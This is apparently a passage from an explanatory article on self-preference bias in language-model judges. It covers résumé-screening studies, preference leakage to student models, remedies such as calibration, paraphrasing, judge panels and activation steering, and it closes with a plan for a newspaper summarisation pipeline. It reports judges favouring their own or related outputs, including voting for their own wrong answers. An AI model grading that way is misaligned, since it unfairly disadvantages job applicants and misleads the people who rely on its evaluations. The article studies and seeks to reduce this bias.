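The value of 0.21 is the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues found between the errors of ten different judges. Errors in two checks by the same model are probably more strongly correlated, since the model has the same knowledge and preferences both times.

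A stable verdict can therefore be misleading. If a model passes the same text five times out of five, the verdict isn't random, but it may still be wrong. The useful figure is the share of known bad texts that pass the first check and then also pass the second. Measuring it requires reference labels for at least a sample of the pool.

Extra checks also reject more good texts. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of good texts and the errors are independent, requiring a text to pass two checks rejects 19% of the good ones. So a second check catches the most bad texts under the same conditions that make it reject the most good ones.

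### Résumés rewritten by the judge

Many job applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and many employers use them to screen those résumés. The main study of self-preference in this setting is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* by Xu, Li and Jiang (2025; a different Xu, Jiannan). They used 2,245 résumés, from 24 occupations, that people had written before language models were widely used. Most résumés opened with a short summary of the applicant's experience and goals. Nine models each read the rest of a résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words, leaving the jobs, skills and education unchanged.

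Each model then compared two summaries for the same person, its own and the human one, shown in random order, and picked the stronger. The first measure is the share of pairs in which the model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. For GPT-4o, the difference was 97.6 percentage points, so it chose its own summary in about 99% of pairs.

Some of that preference may be deserved, so the researchers used two further methods to control for quality. They used a statistical model to adjust for measurable features of the text, including its length, tone, use of pronouns and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people compare summaries without knowing who wrote them.

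They also repeated the experiment with a gentler rewrite, in which the model only polished the human summary and had instructions not to add or remove any information. The table shows seven of the nine judges, with all figures in percentage points:

| Judge | New summary: raw difference | New summary: adjusted for text features | Polished summary: adjusted for text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
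| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The larger models had the strongest preference for their own summaries, between 67 and 82 points after adjustment. These figures are from the latest version of the paper; an earlier version gave 68 to 88. The smallest model's apparent fairness may be due to guessing, since its choices had almost no relation to any feature in the statistical model.

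The adjustment for quality has a serious gap. The judge saw only the summaries, not the rest of the résumé, so a summary with more facts gave it more reason to choose that applicant. In one published example, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly, analytical person who wants a job in customer service. GPT-4o's version mentions work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, a university degree, and fluency in English and Twi. A fair judge could easily prefer the second. Measuring similarity to the rest of the résumé captures some of this difference, but probably not all.

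The polished summaries are better evidence because the two versions are meant to contain the same facts. GPT-4o's adjusted preference fell from 81.9 to 48.7 points, which suggests that the extra facts contributed a good deal. The remaining preference is large, though polishing can make a summary clearer in ways the adjustment doesn't account for.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B also consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the annotators preferred the human version. But each of the 18 annotators judged only 30 pairs, so this check is much smaller than the main experiment.

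### Self-preference or a taste for machine-written résumés?

A judge that prefers its own summaries to human ones may just prefer machine-written prose. The study also compared the summaries of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B with one another, and found far less self-preference. After adjustment, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 12.0 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama's. Llama showed almost no preference either way. GPT-4o favoured its own only slightly over Llama's but preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 17.9 points.

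With human judgements as the reference, none of the differences between models was statistically significant. For example, Llama's estimated preference for its own summaries over GPT-4o's was 12.9 points, with a 95% interval from −21.9 to +47.3, which is wide enough to include a substantial bias in either direction.

GPT-4o's results count especially against the idea that applicants should use the same model as the employer. Before adjustment, it chose DeepSeek's summary over its own in about 70% of pairs, so an applicant screened by GPT-4o would apparently do better with a summary written by DeepSeek.

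The missing control is a comparison between human summaries and summaries by a *different* model. If GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's summaries over human ones about 99% of the time, its preference for its own summaries over human ones would have little to do with having written them. This seems likely, since GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. The reason for the preference makes little difference to a person who wrote their own résumé and lost out, but it matters to an employer choosing a remedy, because switching to another model might not help.

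### A simulated shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Jiannan Xu and colleagues simulated 30 shortlists for each of the 24 occupations. Each was drawn from a pool of ten summaries, with one human-written and one model-written version for each of five applicants. The judge, which had also written the model versions, picked four summaries in order of preference. An unbiased judge would pick two human-written summaries on average.

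The paper reports that applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and the car trade. These figures are averages over three judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B).

The wording understates the effect, because the chart shows the percentage for model-written summaries *minus* the percentage for human ones. If these are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means a split of 80% to 20%, so the model-written summaries were four times as likely to get a place. A 23-point gap means a split of about 62% to 38%, or 1.6 times as likely. Even the smallest advantage is therefore slightly larger than the 1.5 in the invented screening example.

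The effect is still much weaker than the pairwise results suggest. All three judges picked their own summary over the human one in about 98% of pairs or more. If they had applied that preference to the whole pool, model-written summaries would have taken nearly all four places, but they took only about 2.5 to 3.2. This is probably because the pool contained five different people. Two summaries of the same person differ only in their writing, but in a mixed pool a well-qualified applicant can be chosen despite a weaker summary.

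Bias could have a smaller or larger effect in real hiring than in the study, which simulated these choices and didn't observe any employer's decisions. No applicant competes against a second version of themselves, and an employer normally has a job description and the whole résumé, which should make the writing count for less. But a popular job may have four places for hundreds of applicants, and a stricter cut increases the effect of any bias. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), where the first author is a doctoral student, still described the study as a working paper in June 2026.

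The simulation also has only one round, so it doesn't test whether the advantage compounds. An experimenter could test this by putting the same pool of summaries through several cuts and recording each group's pass rate in every round. The pool would need summaries by the judge, by another model and by people, with outside ratings of quality. If the judge's own summaries still passed at a higher rate than the others after the first cut, the advantage would be compounding, as in the invented example. If the pass rates moved closer together, most of the advantage would have come from the first cut.

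### Could one model's style take over?

Jiannan Xu and colleagues also warn of a "lock-in" effect. If résumés in the style of a widely used model keep succeeding, more applicants will adopt that style, and it will become entrenched. People with less access to the model, or less skill in using it, would fall further behind. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers stated that repeated hiring *creates* this effect. In the introduction to the latest version, they say it *could* arise if the advantage persisted. The later wording fits the evidence better, since they never simulated applicants changing their behaviour between hiring rounds.

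The first step of the argument is the more convincing one. If human-written summaries keep losing, applicants have an incentive to use a language model. The second step is that they will converge on the *judge's* model, which requires them to know which model the employer uses and to gain more from it than from any other. GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries shows that the judge's own model doesn't always give the largest gain.

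If nearly every applicant used the same model, its preference for its own style would no longer separate most of them, and the judge would have to rank them by something else. The few who still wrote their own summaries would be at a disadvantage. The summaries might then become so similar that an employer could learn very little from them, even about the best applicants.

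## Reducing the bias in a working pipeline

A builder's first decision is whether a step needs a judge. If a program or a known answer can settle the question, who wrote a text can't affect the verdict, because every text faces the same test. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues could tell when a judge voted for its own failing code because they had run the code. A pipeline that also ran the code wouldn't need the judge's vote.

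However, a program checks only for what someone has written into it. If it checked summaries of the bridge story for "7–4", "£2 million" and "six months", it would reject an accurate summary that said "half a year" and accept an inaccurate one that said the bridge would earn £2 million.

A program that can settle only some of the pairs still helps. In the invented example with a net bias of 14 points, a program that settled 60% of the pairs would reduce the bias on the whole set to 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 points, if the judge were equally biased on all pairs. But the judge may well be more biased on the pairs a program can't settle, since those are the ones where taste counts.

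### A judge unrelated to the writer

The simplest precaution for the remaining texts is to use a different model as judge, but that model may not be independent of the one that wrote them. Developers often train a new model (the *student*) on answers that an existing model wrote, and the student may pick up the older model's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour their own students.

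GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The trained copies then answered 1,305 questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three original models judged pairs of these answers.

Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in a share a of the comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, and in a share b when Gemini is. Both judges see the same answers, so the quality of the students can't explain a difference between a and b. Without ties, the published formula reduces to

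leakage score = (a − b) / (4 × m × (1 − m)), where m = (a + b) / 2

For evenly matched students, the score equals the gap between the win rates from the two judges. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much better. If the judges give the better student 90% and 70% of the wins, the score is 31%.

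| Pair of judges | Leakage score, Mistral students (%) | Leakage score, Qwen students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread, but every pair with a high score includes Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may not favour their students, or their preferences may be so similar that each favours both students. The score can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only disagreement between the judges.

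The experimenters then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. These scores are for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as judges:

| Relation | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

In the inheritance tests, the researchers trained fresh copies of Mistral on answers written by the students. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured these second-generation students almost as much as the first generation. In the family tests, a model from the same family replaced each original judge. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro still favoured the students somewhat, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed little preference for them.

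The type of training also mattered. When the larger models only chose between answers that the student had written (the DPO method described earlier), the score was 5.2%. When the student only saw four sample answers in its prompt, the score was −2.7%. Mixing in text from other sources reduced the bias in proportion to the amount added, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold in mixtures with as little as 10% of the text from the larger models.

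The judges did about as well as chance at recognising their students' answers, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. This fits familiarity better than self-recognition as an explanation of the bias. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, a rewriting model removed the answers' style. The score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini, so style is part of the cause but probably not all of it.

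Developers seldom disclose what they trained a model on, so a builder can't easily tell whether two models are related. One way to check is to give two candidate judges the same pairs of texts and see whether they favour the same writers. Replacing a biased but capable judge with an unbiased one that guesses gains nothing, so the unrelated judge must also be competent.

If a related judge is the only practical one, its scores may need correcting. Li and colleagues tried five remedies on GPT-4, using comparisons with human labels in which one answer came from a GPT-4-related student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. Their measure is

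error bias = share of the student's losing answers that the judge picks − share of its winning answers that the judge rejects

| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| A changed prompt | 18.3 |
| Written reasoning first | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration made much difference, and the researchers call that result preliminary. The method adjusts for the judge's bias using a separate set of examples, which the builder has to collect first and keep representative of the real work. A judge that chose at random would score zero on the bias measure, so anyone who tries a remedy should also check accuracy.

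### Hiding who wrote the text

A judge that recognises its own text by the wording might be fairer if someone changed the wording. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. Llama-3.3-70B then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms, and the judge compared its answer with another model's in both orders. The experimenters kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and the verdict was the same in both orders.

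Judges became more accurate on the questions they had answered incorrectly. The table shows results for four judges from an additional test, before and after the replacement. "Recognition" is how often the judge identified its own answer.

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer is wrong (%) | Recognition (%) | Change in overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 | −0.3 |
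| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 | +2.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 | +0.1 |

These gains are real but small. Kimi-K2 still voted for its own wrong answer 68% of the time. Self-recognition doesn't explain the pattern well, because Mistral hardly ever identified its own answer yet improved the most.

Mahbub and Feng changed only the judge's answer, so any damage to it would push votes towards the other answer, which is always correct in these cases. But judges reacted much less to the same changes in other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. When cases where the judge's own answer was right were also included, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which had been especially prone to defend its mistakes. A builder would do better to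 alter every candidate answer in the same way, though Mahbub and Feng didn't test that.

The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This should have removed the preference if style caused it, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Their explanation is that once the style is the same, the judge votes for the answer it agrees with, and rewording cannot hide a disagreement about the facts.

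This result seems to conflict with the translation experiment by Wenda Xu and colleagues, where models gave higher scores to text they had paraphrased. One possible reason is that judges paraphrase answers badly when they disagree with them. The human quality check doesn't rule this out because it covered only the synonyms.

Another test put style and belief in conflict by showing the judge its own option with the other model's explanation, and the other model's option with its own explanation. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct option when it came with an explanation they had written. So style still influences strong judges, even though removing it doesn't make them fair.

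Two of the three judges may have had no self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control to the same task, Llama-4-Scout kept an excess of 6.5 points, but Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B came out at −6.5 and −7.6. If so, changing the words may still have made these two judges more accurate, but not by reducing self-preference.

Restyling worked better on code for one model. A separate model rewrote programs in a different coding style, and the experimenters ran tests to confirm that the programs' output was unchanged. Averaged over six opponents, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on its own failures rose from about 32% to 48%, while Llama-3.1-70B's rose only from 25% to 30%. The published percentages imply very few programs per opponent (apparently 22 against GPT-3.5), so the larger gain could be partly due to chance.

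### Changing the instructions

Telling the judge to be fair takes almost no effort. Jiannan Xu and colleagues told their résumé judges to ignore where a summary came from and consider only its content. They also tried a majority vote with smaller models. Across the models they tested, the two remedies reduced the preference for machine-written summaries over human ones by between 17% and 63%. A judge with GPT-4o's adjusted preference of 82 points would still have a preference of between 30 and 68 points after a reduction in that range.

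Even the best of those outcomes is a large bias. Changing the prompt did nothing for GPT-4 in the student experiment, so a builder should measure an instruction's effect rather than assume it worked. The effect is also likely to be limited, because an instruction to ignore authorship can help if the judge's scores depend on a guess about who wrote the text, but not if the judge rates familiar wording as clearer or repeats its original mistake.

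Yang and colleagues had their judge choose the better of two answers on each of five dimensions, which were relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won at least three won the comparison. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall judgment more easily than five specific ones.

They report an average reduction of 31.5% in four models with a strong preference for their own answers. Most of that comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. Given that average, the other three models (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma-3 models) can have improved by only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers averaged. That is a drop of two to four points each, and the typical standard error is about two points.

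Splitting the question into dimensions does not automatically reduce bias. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of choosing its own answer on each of five dimensions when the answers are equally good. If the five votes are independent, its answer wins the majority 68% of the time, so the vote magnifies a bias that affects every dimension. Splitting helps only if the specific questions make the judge less biased on individual dimensions, which seems to have happened with LongCat.

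The paper leaves some doubt about whether the judges stayed as accurate. Yang and colleagues state that the judges still picked the better answer in clear-cut pairs about as often as before, but they don't give the figures alongside that claim. The answers in those pairs differ widely in quality, so a judge could pass this test and still have become worse at close comparisons. The method also takes more computation than a single vote, and the researchers didn't report results for judges that mark their own work down, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

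### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that works through a problem before voting may notice that its own answer was wrong. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges voted for their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out their reasoning first, and they recommend long reasoning as a remedy. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control and found only limited evidence of a benefit.

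Both findings could be right. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time, and that reasoning lowers these rates to 40% and 20%. The judge would then vote for wrong answers much less often, but it would still favour its own by 20 percentage points.

The experiments also tested different kinds of reasoning. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues included models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason at length, whereas Roytburg and colleagues asked ordinary chat models to think step by step. Results on open-ended text give little support for step-by-step prompting. Li and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4's error bias by about two points, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

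It makes sense to ask the judge for reasoning when there is something to work out, such as whether a sum is right or a claim appears in the source. If two summaries differ only in style, the judge may just write a longer justification for the one it already preferred.

### Several judges

A panel of judges dilutes any one judge's favouritism, and Mahbub and Feng consider a majority vote of decisive judges one of the most effective remedies. The choice of panel members matters a great deal. In the hiring study, the researchers had the main judge vote alongside smaller models, which they chose because those models were worse at recognising their own text.

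Weak judges can make a panel look fairer just by adding noise. Suppose a judge picks its own summary 99% of the time, and two other judges flip coins. The majority then picks the first judge's summary with probability

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.99 ≈ 0.75

Adding two models that choose at random shrinks the gap between the two summaries from 98 points to 49, although no judge on the panel has improved. The same two models would reduce the accuracy of a judge that is right 90% of the time to 70%. A lower bias score after adding small models therefore doesn't prove that the panel's decisions are better.

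Adding good judges helps less if they make the same errors. At the error correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured, three judges are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8. Replacing a judge that repeats the others' errors is usually better than adding another like it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use a panel to correct individual judges. Their method starts with Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each comparison,

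new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

Here the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one comparison can move the rating. Ordinary Elo uses the same K every time. In UDA, a small neural network sets K for each comparison and replaces the win or loss with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the one the judge would have written, so it can give less weight to a vote that looks like favouritism. The researchers trained it to pull every judge's ratings towards the average of ten judges, without human labels.

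They trained the network on 500 prompts and tested it on 100 new ones with human preferences. The spread is the average standard deviation of the ratings across judges.

| Method | Spread between judges (Elo points) | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo, one judge at a time | 194 | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 | 0.81 |
| UDA without the judge's own answer as input | 66 | 0.51 |
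| Plain average of the ten judges | – | 0.89 |

The version without the judge's own answer produced the most agreement among the judges but matched human judgments least well. Judges can evidently converge on the wrong ranking, so agreement within a panel is a poor test of whether a remedy works.

The plain average did best, but the network is probably cheaper to use because, once trained, it can adjust one judge's votes without the other nine. It still needs that judge's own answer to every prompt. With only ten models to rank, the difference between 0.81 and 0.89 is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main risk, which is that if most of the judges share a preference, such as for long answers, the average will include it and the correction will spread it to the rest.

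### Changing the judge from the inside

Anyone with access to a model's internal workings can try to remove the bias there. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. In the usual form of *activation steering*, researchers average the activations from cases that show an unwanted behaviour and subtract the average from cases that don't. This gives a direction v. While the model judges, they shift its activations h away from that direction:

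h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper by Roytburg and several of the same colleagues, applies steering to self-preference.

The judge may stop voting for its own answers even when they are better. Mahbub and Feng report that this happened in *Breaking the Mirror*, with roughly half of the correct decisions reversed. They print the range as 0.47% to 0.93%, which fits that description only if the figures are proportions rather than percentages. By comparison, they found that replacing two words largely preserved the judge's votes for its own answers when those answers were better.

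In the invented example of 100 pairs, Judge A casts 54 deserved votes for itself and 20 undeserved ones, and gets 74 verdicts right in all. Suppose steering corrects every undeserved vote but also reverses half of the deserved ones. This would remove the favouritism but reduce the number of correct verdicts to 27 + 40 = 67.

Steering also requires the model's weights, so builders who use a closed model can't apply it. For now, steering seems more useful for studying the bias than for running a pipeline.

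### A plan for one pipeline

Suppose a newspaper group summarises 300 stories a week. Models A and C, from different developers, each write four drafts of every summary. A judge removes the weak drafts and picks the best of the rest, and model A refines it. The group could combine the remedies like this:

1. **List the facts before drafting.** An editor reads each story and notes what the summary must contain. For the bridge story, this is the decision to close it, the vote, the cost and the length of the closure. At two minutes a story, the lists take ten hours a week. Reading all 2,400 drafts at a minute each would take forty.
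2. **Run the simple checks.** A program compares names, figures and length with the list. It flags a missing "six months" for the judge to look at, in case the draft says "half a year".
3. **Make a lenient first cut.** Two judges unrelated to A, C or each other check each draft separately against the list and the story. A draft goes out only if both reject it.
4. **Choose between the survivors.** One of these judges compares the remaining drafts in pairs, in both orders. If its verdict changes with the order, the editor chooses or the pair counts as a tie.
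5. **Refine with outside feedback.** Model A receives the missing facts and any false claims that the judges found, and doesn't mark its own work. A new draft replaces the old one only if it has more of the listed facts, or fewer false claims, and is no worse on the other count. The loop stops after two rounds, and the system keeps every draft.
6. **Audit the judges.** Editors label a random sample of drafts, including rejected ones, without seeing who wrote them. They then compare how often each judge passes equally good drafts by A and C. Detecting a bias of about 6 points may take some 200 suitable items, as calculated earlier, so the group would collect them over several weeks and repeat the audit whenever a model changes.

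The first cut is lenient because no later step can recover a rejected draft. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 20% of good drafts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.21. Requiring both judges' approval would lose about 33% of the good drafts at the first cut, while requiring only one approval would lose about 7%. The one-approval rule also lets more bad drafts through, but the pipeline has two later steps that can catch them.

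The outside check helps most at the start, in the editor's list, because it adds information that doesn't depend on any model's reading of the story. The same ten hours of work improve the first cut, the feedback and the decision to keep a rewrite. An error in the list would mislead all three, so a second editor should check some of the lists. If there is more time, the next best step is to read a sample of rejected drafts, because an editor who reads only the finished summaries can catch a false claim but won't learn that the judge rejected a better draft.
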